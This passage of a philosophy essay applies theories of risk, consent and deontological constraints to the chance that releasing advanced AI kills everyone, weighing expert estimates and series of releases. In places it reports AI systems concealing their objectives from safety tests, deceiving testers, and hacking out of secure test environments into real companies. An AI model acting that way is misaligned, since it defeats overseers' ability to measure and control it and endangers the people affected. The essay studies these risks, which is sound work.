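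Frick defends the ex ante view by considering one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value for her of 8 and the second 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child, so doctors who choose it can tell each child, whatever happens, that they did what was best for that child given what they knew. Rüger notes that Scanlon, who had judged principles by their outcomes, later changed his position and credited Frick.

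Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it because of a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one ordinary and 25 reinforced. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the reinforced boxes, which will deflect the bullets but leave the 25 hostages disfigured. If the bystander can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will spare her. If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in which box, and each hostage has the same chance of being in the ordinary one. Suppose an unharmed life is worth 10, a disfigured life 9.5 and death 0. Shooting at the ordinary box then gives each hostage an expected value of about 9.62, and shooting at the others gives each about 9.52. Ex ante contractualism therefore lets Zeta die when the glass is opaque, though it would spare her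 if the glass were clear, and it is hard to believe that the glass could make that difference.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a possible repair, which is to discount complaints by *objective* risk rather than by what anyone knows. On a natural reading, Zeta's position is already settled, so her objective risk is 100% even if nobody can see her. But this would be little use to someone like the marksman, because each skier is already innocent or guilty and he has to decide without knowing which.

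The ex post view has the opposite problem. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses aircraft that occasionally drop debris on people who live under flight paths. Someone will eventually be badly injured, and that person's complaint outweighs any single passenger's complaint about not being able to fly. So the ex post view seems to prohibit air travel, along with any other activity in which a serious injury is foreseeable and no individual gains as much as the victim loses.

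Fried's (2012) *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* concludes that neither version gives contractualists what they want. The ex post view leads to what John Broome called "moral gridlock", in which someone can veto almost any action. The ex ante view avoids this, but when risks fall fairly evenly, the principles that give each person the best prospects are roughly the ones that produce the most total wellbeing. Contractualists then end up adding together different people's gains and losses, which they set out to avoid.

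Many contractualists try to judge harms that are certain by their outcomes and harms that are uncertain by people's prospects. Scanlon held that a broadcaster must interrupt a World Cup match to rescue a worker, Jones, who is in severe pain under its equipment, however many viewers are watching. He also held that the broadcaster may build new transmission towers to improve reception, even though some builders will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Fried thinks this distinction depends on the harm to Jones being certain, and she objects that no harm is certain in advance.

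Whether a harm counts as certain can also depend on how one describes the act. In Fried's example, a flu vaccine kills one recipient in a million, and ten million people will get it. One can describe this as a one-in-a-million risk to each person or as ten expected deaths. The programme is the same either way, so it can't be permissible under one description and forbidden under the other. This doesn't refute Frick, who can still distinguish knowing that someone will die from knowing who it will be. But Rüger's opaque boxes cast doubt on whether that distinction should matter so much.

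Kumar accepts the ex ante view and permits air travel as long as the airlines take due care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. Endörfer argues that in many cases the view can't support the claim to compensation. Suppose each of ten million people under the flight paths has a one-in-a-million chance of injury, and the Amish farmer, Jeb, loses an arm. If his complaint is only against the risk, it seems to justify compensation only for the risk, which is one dollar if an arm is worth a million dollars in damages. To explain why Jeb should get the full million, a contractualist has to take account of what actually happened to him.

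The two versions differ less when a single small risk threatens everyone at once. Endörfer allows that even ex post contractualists might discount complaints when nobody's injury is foreseeable. Suppose a reactor has a 1% chance of killing everyone in a town and will otherwise harm nobody. Unlike in the aircraft case, most likely nobody will be harmed. On both versions, each resident's complaint may then be against a 1% chance of death, though contractualists disagree about how to discount it.

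### Consent

A patient who gives actual consent to a risky operation can't complain that the surgeon exposed her to the risk, provided that the surgeon told her about it and took proper care. But if a risk needs the consent of everyone it affects, everyone has a veto. Hansson points out that any resident could then forbid the rest of the town to drive, and they could forbid her to heat her house with coal, resulting in a "society of stalemates".

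Philosophers often turn instead to hypothetical consent, asking what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Hansson objects that people follow different rules for dealing with risk, and that nobody has shown that cautious and adventurous people would agree on the same policy. If a philosopher assumes that everyone follows one rule, such as maximizing expected value, that rule already determines the policy and the agreement adds nothing.

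Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers what consent requires of companies developing advanced AI, which he thinks could kill everyone. He observes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the world's eight billion people for permission to risk their lives, whereas the reckless taxi driver in Häggström's opening example at least asks his passengers. At first sight, it seems immoral to risk people's lives without their informed consent.

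Häggström nevertheless concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit large engineering projects. His closest comparison is geoengineering, which would also affect nearly everyone on the planet. If each person had a veto, such projects could not go ahead, and neither could much of the technological progress that has made people richer. Without one, some people will bear consequences they didn't agree to. Häggström cites Hansson's view that it would be wrong to call this informed consent, because individuals could not opt out.

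Häggström still argues that the companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent" from the population. Part of his reason doesn't depend on the danger of extinction, since the companies' plans are likely to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if they succeed. Obtaining this consent would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters who are well informed about it. In August 2025, he wrote that neither existed. He also cites polls suggesting that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race towards superintelligence, but poll responses fall far short of the kind of consent he describes.

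A vote would give AI developers a better claim to legitimacy than acting alone would, but it probably would not amount to consent. People who voted against the risk would not have agreed to it, and children would have had no vote. An election in the United States, where Häggström says the leading companies are based, would leave out about 95% of the people at risk.

A vote may be better understood as part of what makes a system of risks fair in Hansson's sense. But a vote alone would not satisfy his rule, which also requires the system to benefit each person it exposes and to give her a fair share of the advantages. A majority could approve a technology that endangers everyone and mainly enriches its owners. The developers also could not rely on Kumar's second condition, since nobody would be left to claim compensation for human extinction. They would have to justify the risk beforehand,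 including to those who voted against it.

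## Whether a small chance of AI catastrophe triggers the duty not to harm

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone, though nobody at the company wants that to happen. The release breaks a constraint against killing only if the constraint covers unintended deaths and a 1% chance is enough to trigger it.

### Killing that nobody intends

Many absolutists limit the constraint to intended killing, partly so that it doesn't forbid driving, which risks killing people. On that version, the company would not break the constraint even if the chance of catastrophe were 50%, because the deaths would be neither its goal nor its means of making money. The marksman intends to kill the skier and is unsure only whether the skier is innocent, whereas the company is sure that the people at risk are innocent and unsure only whether they will die.

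An absolutist can still condemn the release, because the doctrine of double effect usually also requires that the good an act does be great enough to justify the harm the agent foresees. But applying that condition means weighing goods against harms, so the absolute constraint would play no part in the verdict.

A few people in the industry may have worse motives. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary hostile to utilitarianism, cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior to people, and about 5% because they think AIs would be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's guesses, and people can be comfortable with an outcome without aiming at it. The commentary also warns about people who would like humanity to survive but would risk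 its extinction for a universe full of happy AIs. A constraint on intended killing would not forbid them from taking that risk, because they would foresee the danger without intending it. The constraint would apply to someone who released a system in order to kill people and replace them with AIs, however unlikely the plan was to work.

For everyone else, the relevant constraint has to be a broader one against killing people, intentionally or not. A developer might object that the AI would do the killing, not the company. This excuse is similar to that of an arms dealer who supplies a dictator, but weaker, because the developer created the AI and the dealer didn't create the dictator.

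### How large the chance is

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that AI will kill everyone, and some of the most prominent figures measure something else. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons. For each of 24 kinds of risk, experts on that risk estimated how likely various levels of harm were by late 2030. They gave one set of estimates assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and another assuming that both make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

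| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI with goals people did not intend | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with the extra efforts, none fell below 5%. But a "catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A market crash that killed nobody could qualify, so the 21.5% is not the probability of extinction, or even of killing anyone.

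Saeri and colleagues warn that these numbers are averages of people's beliefs, not measured frequencies. They also did not ask for the probability that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. Estimates are much lower under stricter definitions of catastrophe. They cite tournaments in which forecasters used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, and gave estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

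Some developers give much higher figures. According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for making sure that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, does what people want. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

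Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated the risk at 10% to 25%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes this as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes it as the chance that AI destroys humanity. The difference matters for a constraint against killing, since some people count a loss of human control as "doom" even if everyone survives. Scribner also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, estimates 10% to 20% but calls all such numbers wild guesses, and that Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

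It is hard to know which way the developers' statements are biased. VandeHei and Allen mention critics who think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. But Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says that executives tone down their fears in public. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

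So the chance may not be small. These estimates are for AI as a whole, and any one release would account for only part of the risk. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is lower than every estimate quoted here, but it is a useful test because a constraint that applies at that probability will also apply at any higher one.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström thinks AI developers are already taking a risk that nobody should accept. In his opening example, a taxi carrying a family of three approaches a canal bridge that is starting to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse.

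Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He notes three differences: nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and Altman has not asked the people at risk. He thinks all three give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has.

The verdict on the driver is clearly right, but we don't need a constraint against harming to explain it. If each passenger has 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens each one's life expectancy by about 146 days in exchange for five minutes, so a consequentialist would refuse too.

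Testing whether a duty not to harm applies at a 1% risk requires a case where the benefit is larger and goes to someone else. Suppose the taxi is also carrying a donor organ that will save one patient if it arrives in time, and the passengers don't want to jump. Leaving aside the driver's own life, jumping causes 0.03 expected deaths and saves one life, so a consequentialist who counts only deaths would jump. A moderate who gives killing a weight of 1,000 would jump only to save more than 30 patients. Anyone who thinks the driver must not jump for one patient believes the constraint still has some force at 1%.

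AI development is more like this second taxi, because its benefits might include saving many lives. The possible benefits are greater as well as the possible harms, so Häggström's second difference does not clearly count against Altman.

### Who has to show that the risk is small

The first difference is that nobody knows the probability, so Häggström thinks developers should bear the burden of showing convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. This fits the evidence reading of subjective permissibility. A driver who backs out of a garage without looking can't defend herself by saying that nobody had proved there was a child behind the car. The experts in the Delphi survey also gave most of the responsibility for managing AI risks to general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies such as regulators. They gave much less to the public, whom they judged among the most vulnerable.

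Häggström argues that safety tests can't currently meet this burden, because no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will face after its release, and because a capable model might deceive its testers. According to Nolan, Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are.

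The Manhattan Project carried out the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945 even though some of its physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees the same pattern in 2023, when OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, called for more research, and released it.

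The atmosphere could not have ignited, so the Trinity test was objectively permissible as far as that danger goes. Whether it was subjectively permissible depends on how good the physicists' argument was at the time, not on the outcome. They could calculate from known nuclear physics whether the reaction would spread, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligent system would do. So although the test shows that governments have taken this kind of risk before, it gives AI developers little help in justifying theirs.

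The burden of proof also doesn't determine how small the risk must be. A developer who proved that the chance of extinction was exactly one in a million would have met Häggström's demand for evidence, but would still need to know whether that risk is acceptable.

### Everyday risks and the Faust parameter

*If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Decker argues that deontologists would struggle to oppose AI development without hypocrisy. People endanger others when they drive to work or have a conversation while sick with the flu. Someone who plays outside might even catch a disease that wipes out humanity. So the mere fact that AI might kill people doesn't settle the argument, and Decker thinks that anyone who then argues about the numbers has accepted consequentialism.

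The first part of this is right, and Häggström agrees with it. He would not object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization, because he thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to start a global catastrophe. (A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.) But arguing about numbers does not make someone a consequentialist. A moderate deontologist with a weight of 1,000 argues about numbers and still refuses to kill one person to save nine hundred. Someone can also drive to work and object to a 1% chance of killing everyone without being a hypocrite, just as they can drive to work and object to drunk driving.

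Decker also argues that extinction is nothing special, because everyone alive will die anyway. But murder victims would also have died eventually, and that doesn't excuse murder.

According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction at which that person would still let AI development continue, and put his own at 2%. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance comes to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson would accept that risk because other things also threaten to wipe out humanity, and AI might save us from them.

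The 2% is therefore the risk Aaronson would accept for a particular benefit, not a probability threshold, and a deontologist should require a larger benefit for the same risk. If a killing counts K times as much as a death one fails to prevent, taking a 2% chance of causing extinction is worth it only if doing so lowers the chance of extinction from other causes by more than 2 × K percentage points. With K at 1, as for a consequentialist, that is 2 points. With K at 10 it is 20 points, and with K at 50 or more it is impossible, since nothing can lower a risk by more than 100 points.

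Aaronson treats how much risk of catastrophe to accept as a matter of individual judgement. That would be fine if each person could run only the risk they accepted, but an AI catastrophe would also kill people who accepted none.

### When the people at risk also stand to gain

Most constraints protect one person from being used or endangered for the benefit of others. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that superintelligence is different because the people it endangers are also the people it might save. Bostrom thinks developing it is more like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics make.

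His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it might cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the chance that it goes badly. Launching it then raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

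This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If success would add only 20 years, so that people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the same formula gives a limit of 33%. Bostrom also considers people who care less about additional years the more they already have. He notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately.

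In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out consent, future generations and what people want. He suspects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Decker, by contrast, believes people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Neither offers survey evidence. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that considering only existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered, though it may be one part of a better view.

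Leaving out future generations is a serious omission in an overall assessment, but less so for the duty not to kill. Using Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people, Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to ten billion expected deaths, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today are counted. Nearly all of the ten billion are people who would never be born, and preventing someone's birth isn't killing them. Häggström now considers it unnecessary to bring in future generations, since the risk to people alive today is reason enough to worry.

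A different objection, from a deontologist, is that Bostrom gives killing people and letting them die the same weight. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. A developer who waits lets those people die, whereas a developer whose system causes extinction kills everyone. Suppose that a successful launch would prevent all 62 million deaths a year. If killing and letting die count equally, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If a killing counts ten times as much, the threshold falls to 0.08 points, and if it counts a thousand times as much, the threshold is less than one in 100,000.

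Bostrom could reply that nobody applies such weights to surgeons. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 10% chance of killing the patient if the patient would otherwise die within months, and the benefit doesn't have to be a thousand times as great as the risk. This is a good reply, but it relies on the patient's consent. A surgeon who operated on someone who had refused would wrong that patient, even if the expected benefit outweighed the risk.

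The surgery comparison also assumes a single patient. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people. If success would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with ten years left would gain on average from a launch with any risk below 67%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk was below 25%. At a risk of 40%, the launch would be like surgery for the first person, but it would endanger the second for someone else's benefit.

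### Eight billion separate risks and one shared risk

Extinction also differs from most dangers in that everyone lives or dies together. Consider two releases:

- A chemical reaches everyone on Earth and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each person, independently of the others.
- An AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and will otherwise harm nobody.

Both releases expose each person to the same chance of death, and both have 8,000 expected deaths. But the chemical will almost certainly kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people, and the chance that it kills nobody is one divided by a number with more than 3,000 digits. The AI system has a 99.9999% chance of killing nobody.

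| What the rule looks at | Chemical | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, multiplied by K | 8,000 × K | 8,000 × K |
| Each person's chance of being killed | one in a million | one in a million |
| Each person's prospects beforehand | one-in-a-million chance of death | one-in-a-million chance of death |
| The chance that the act kills anyone | practically 100% | one in a million |
| Complaints afterwards | thousands of people have died | most likely nobody has died |

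The moderate's weight, the threshold that Aboodi and colleagues apply to each potential victim, and ex ante contractualism all treat the two releases alike. A threshold for the whole act treats them very differently, and so does ex post contractualism if it discounts complaints about injuries that nobody foresees.

Someone with a threshold of 5% for the whole act must not release the chemical, whatever good it would do, but may release an AI system with a 4.9% chance of killing everyone if the benefits are large enough. Releasing the AI system would mean 392 million expected deaths, 49,000 times as many as releasing the chemical. This looks like a decisive objection to the rule if it is supposed to protect people from being killed, because every person is in far more danger from the AI system.

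When the expected deaths are equal, there is some reason to prefer the shared risk, since it will probably do no harm. People in the experiments that Nelkin and colleagues describe had a similar preference, but in those scenarios many people would survive. Extinction would leave nobody to carry on, so it would also end every family, country and project. This is a strong reason to think the AI system's risk is the worse of the two, but it concerns what would be lost, not how many people the developer would wrong.

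The theory with two scores also leaves it unclear how to represent mass killing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the first score is −1 if an act breaks a constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so killing eight billion people gets the same first score as killing one. The expected first score is about −1 for releasing the chemical and −0.000001 for releasing the AI system, so this version ranks releasing the AI system as far better. If the first score instead counts the people killed, its expected value is −8,000 for both releases.

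### The rules at one in a million, 1% and 10%

The table below applies the main rules to a single release that might kill everyone. The thresholds and weights are illustrations, and no one has shown that any of them is correct.

| Rule | One in a million | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of killing anyone | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| No intended killing | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply |
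| Probability threshold of 5% | below | below | forbids |
| Probability threshold of 0.1% | below | forbids | forbids |
| Two scores, counting every risk | forbids if not releasing is safer | the same | the same |
| Ceiling of 100, killing everyone worth −1,000 | permits for enough good | permits for enough good | forbids |
| Ceiling of 100, each killing worth −1,000 | forbids | forbids | forbids |
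| K = 1,000 | must save over 8 million | must save over 80 billion | must save over 800 billion |
| K = 10 | must save over 80,000 | must save over 800 million | must save over 8 billion |

For the two probability thresholds, "below" means that the constraint no longer applies and the developer only has to weigh the likely good and bad effects. At one in a million, the bad effects still include 8,000 expected deaths.

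If extinction is the only danger, the disagreement over the two skiers hardly matters, because everyone shares one risk. The chance that the release kills somebody is then the same as the chance that it kills any particular person, so a threshold gives the same answer whether it applies to the whole act or to each potential victim. But a product with hundreds of millions of users will very probably contribute to somebody's death in other ways, as any popular car does. A threshold for the whole act would therefore forbid its release even if the chance of extinction were zero, which makes a threshold for each person much easier to defend.

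Two less common kinds of threshold give different results. Tarsney's threshold of 0.5 would not forbid imposing even a 10% chance of extinction, although his stricter version, which relies on uncertainty about background value, might. Lee-Stronach's rule for ignoring unlikely outcomes, with his example cut-off of 1 to 99 odds, would have a developer ignore a one-in-a-million chance and count a 10% chance, while a 1% chance is exactly at the cut-off. But he also wants the cut-off to depend on the stakes, which are as high as they can be here.

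Knowledge and normality don't fit in the table because they depend on where the probability comes from. Suppose developers had a well-tested method for controlling their systems, with a one-in-a-million chance of a hidden flaw. They might then know that the release was safe, and a disaster would need a special explanation. Suppose instead that one training run in a million produces a murderous system, and nobody can tell which. This is a lottery, so both rules would count the risk, however small. At present, if Hubinger is right that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence, its developers don't know that it would be safe. If they built it without a plan, a good outcome might be the one that needed a special explanation.

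The risk that the theory with a ceiling tolerates depends heavily on how it counts killings. If killing everyone counts as one violation worth −1,000, and the value of saving lives has the earlier ceiling of 100, the greatest tolerable risk of extinction is just under 10%, the same as for killing one person. Under the earlier formula, saving 22 people would then justify a 9% chance of killing everyone, which nobody should accept.

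If each killing counts separately, killing everyone is worth −8 trillion, and the greatest tolerable risk falls to 100 divided by 8 trillion, or one in 80 billion. This is more sensible about killing but too strict about rescue. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone unless a rocket deflected it, and the rocket had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone itself, the theory would require letting the asteroid hit. The rocket's risk would count for −8,000, while saving all of humanity would count for less than 100.

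The moderate's weight, K, avoids both results. Saving everyone alive justifies a risk of extinction of at most 1/K, because the eight billion lives saved have to outweigh K × the risk × eight billion lives lost. With K at 1,000, the limit is 0.1%, so saving people now alive could never justify a 1% or 10% risk. The rocket would be permissible. At a risk of one in a million, the AI system would have to save more than eight million people, about as many as die worldwide in 47 days. Releasing it could be permissible if it would bring forward a cure for ageing and disease by two months.

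But moderates probably need a much lower weight than 1,000 for deaths that nobody intends, as the drive to the shops showed. With K at 10, a 1% risk would require saving more than 800 million people, roughly the number who die in 13 years at the current rate. A 10% risk would require saving more people than are now alive. So a moderate who gives unintended killing even ten times the weight of letting die can't accept the risk that Hubinger describes in order to save people now alive.

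A contractualist who judges risks by people's prospects might accept some risk of AI catastrophe. Someone with 40 years left breaks even on a one-in-a-million risk if success adds 21 minutes to her life. A 1% risk requires about five extra months, and a 10% risk about four and a half extra years. These gains are not large if AI can cure ageing. Hansson's rule also requires that the gains be fairly shared, which Bostrom's arithmetic does not guarantee.

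Even so, a contractualist has to compare the release with delaying it, as well as with never building superintelligence. In many of Bostrom's own models, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once the systems exist, because he expects safety research to progress fastest then. If waiting a year would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, a person in good health could reasonably reject an immediate launch, even if she would gain from it on average, but someone with a month to live could just as reasonably object to the delay.

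## What counts as the risky act when there are many releases and many developers

A rule can permit each release of a new model but forbid a company's whole series of releases over years. It can also permit what each company does but forbid what the industry does as a whole.

### A fixed risk for every release

Häggström warns against using a Faust parameter, such as Aaronson's 2%, to decide whether to release a particular model. If Altman may release GPT-5 at a 2% risk of extinction, then he may presumably release GPT-6 and GPT-7 at the same risk, and other companies may do likewise with new versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After "a few dozen releases", Häggström writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, it takes 35:

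1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

For the total risk from 35 releases to stay at 2%, each release could carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700. Aaronson's 2% was for continued AI development, so the objection applies only to someone who uses that figure separately for each model.

This resembles the problem of the two skiers, but the same eight billion people face every release, so Aboodi and colleagues can't reply that nobody bears the combined risk. At the start of the series, each person has a 51% chance of dying from it. A threshold of 5% for each potential victim must therefore apply either to the series as a whole or to each release. If it applies to the series, it permits two releases (a combined risk of 3.96%) and forbids the third (5.88%). If it applies to each release, it permits them all, however high the combined risk becomes.

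Counting risks that have already passed would be odd, though. If the first 34 models were harmless, the people alive when the thirty-fifth is released face only its 2% risk. The 51% is the risk of adopting a policy of 35 releases, so it counts against the policy and against anyone who could have refused to adopt it.

Moderates who multiply by probabilities also have to consider the whole series of releases. Their test gives the same answer for two acts together as for each separately only when neither act changes the other's effects. A later release that causes extinction would undo whatever good the earlier ones did. If the first release cures someone of cancer, for example, that person has only about a 50% chance of surviving the other 34.

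Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, rather than for each release, that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable. Assessing models together comes closer to judging a whole programme, but each report still describes the risk at one point in time. A company that accepted an independent 1% risk of extinction in every half-yearly report would accept a total risk of about 18% over ten years.

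### Shared flaws and changing risks

The 51% figure assumes that each release's risk is independent of the others. Suppose instead that all developers use the same training method, which has a 2% chance of making every model trained with it murderous. Then either every release is deadly or none is, so 35 releases carry the same 2% risk as one. The first release would carry all of that risk, and cancelling the others would not reduce it.

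The risk of each release may also change as safety research improves or as models become more capable.

| Risk of each release | Total over 35 releases |
|---|---|
| 2% every time, independent | 51% |
| 2% chance of one flaw that makes every release deadly | 2% |
| Starts at 2% and halves each time | 3.9% |
| Starts at 2% and falls by a tenth each time | 18% |
| Starts at 2% and rises by a twentieth each time | 85% |

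Developers probably share some flaws. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) reports that Samuel Marks pointed to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. Marks added that researchers can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

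A shared flaw lowers the total risk only if surviving one release is good evidence that the next is safe. Häggström thinks that released models have caused no society-wide disaster mostly because they are not yet capable enough. If so, the same flaw could be harmless in 34 models and lethal in the 35th.

A developer also can't assume that the risk falls with each release. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Its estimate went up, though this doesn't show that the new model was more dangerous than the last one.

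### Accepting extinction risk again and again

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should stop accepting any increase in the risk of extinction, starting now. Someone who is open to good reasons for risking extinction might have approved the first nuclear test, and later the first particle accelerator, despite fears that the accelerator could produce a black hole. More such reasons will come up, and if people keep accepting them, the risks will add up until extinction is nearly certain. So people have to refuse at some point, and they can't safely plan to do it later, because anyone who accepts one postponement can accept another.

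The essay compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 83 million.

Extinction becomes nearly certain only if the risks don't shrink quickly enough. A series of risks that starts at 2% and halves each time never adds up to more than 4%. Even a constant risk of one in a million per year would take about 690,000 years to reach an even chance of extinction. A person can also set a limit on the total risk, and so accept one risk without being committed to the next. The worry about postponement is harder to answer, because the people who set the limit may themselves want to exceed it.

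The essay allows two exceptions. One is that AI might lower the total risk of extinction, for example by helping the nuclear powers to disarm. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that delaying superintelligence gives people more time to work on alignment but exposes them for longer to other dangers, such as synthetic biology, that a superintelligence might remove. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and launching a superintelligence now carries a 10% risk but would remove the other dangers if it went well. Waiting ten years would add about 1% of risk from other sources, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI to below about 9.1%. One commenter on the LessWrong essay thinks the risk of literal extinction from anything except AI is vanishingly small for the foreseeable future, in which case almost any improvement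 in safety would justify the wait.

Lowering the total risk of extinction would satisfy a consequentialist but not necessarily a deontologist. As with Aaronson's 2%, a moderate deontologist who counts killing as K times worse than failing to prevent a death may cause a risk of extinction only to prevent one at least K times as large.

The essay's other exception is for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction. Its example is the fear that China will use AI to take over the world and impose a tyranny like the one in George Orwell's *1984*. But most people who live under oppressive governments still want to live. A developer who risked killing them to spare them from tyranny would have trouble justifying that to them.

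The commenter who thinks other extinction risks are tiny also objects that success at building a superintelligence would not be "just another draw out of the extinction urn", because success is expected to bring lasting safety and no further draws. If this is right, the roulette comparison is misleading, since surviving one round of roulette doesn't make the next one safer. A single 10% risk could then be better than a 0.2% risk every year for a century, which adds up to about 18%.

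This reply justifies at most the launch that ends the series. Releasing GPT-5 didn't stop anyone from releasing a more dangerous model, so the reply can't justify the risks of the many releases before the last one. A system that ended the series would have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, which would give it, or whoever controlled it, enormous power. The commenter concludes that people should work towards a coordinated pause lasting decades.

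### "Others will build it anyway"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he gives AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify that risk. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might do so anyway.

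To assess this justification, we need to separate the risk a company adds from the risk it takes part in. Suppose the industry has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and one company's systems account for 5 percentage points of that. If the company withdrew, its staff and customers would go to its rivals, whose share would rise from 15 points to 19.

| Risk | Size | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the whole industry | 20% | 1.6 billion |
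| From the company's own systems | 5% | 400 million |
| Added by the company's presence | 1 point | 80 million |

A consequentialist cares about the 80 million deaths that the company adds. A moderate must compare the deaths the company would cause with those it would allow by leaving. With K at 10, the 400 million deaths it would cause count as 4 billion, while the 320 million it would allow still count as 320 million. So pointing to its rivals reduces the case against the company by only 8%.

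Now suppose the company is so careful that the risk would rise from 20% to 25% without it. If it stays, it still causes 400 million expected deaths, but if it leaves, it allows 800 million. A moderate with a K above 2 must tell it to leave, even though everyone would then be more likely to die. This is like refusing to push one of the three people in suitcases when the push would improve everyone's chances of survival.

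Which risk matters depends on the reason for the constraint. If the reason is to avoid being a killer, the 5% risk matters and the rivals are irrelevant. If the reason is to respect what each person can object to, people whose chance of death falls from 25% to 20% have little to object to. That would excuse the careful company, but not the one that raises the risk from 19% to 20%. On this view, the company has to show that it makes people safer, not just that it makes little difference.

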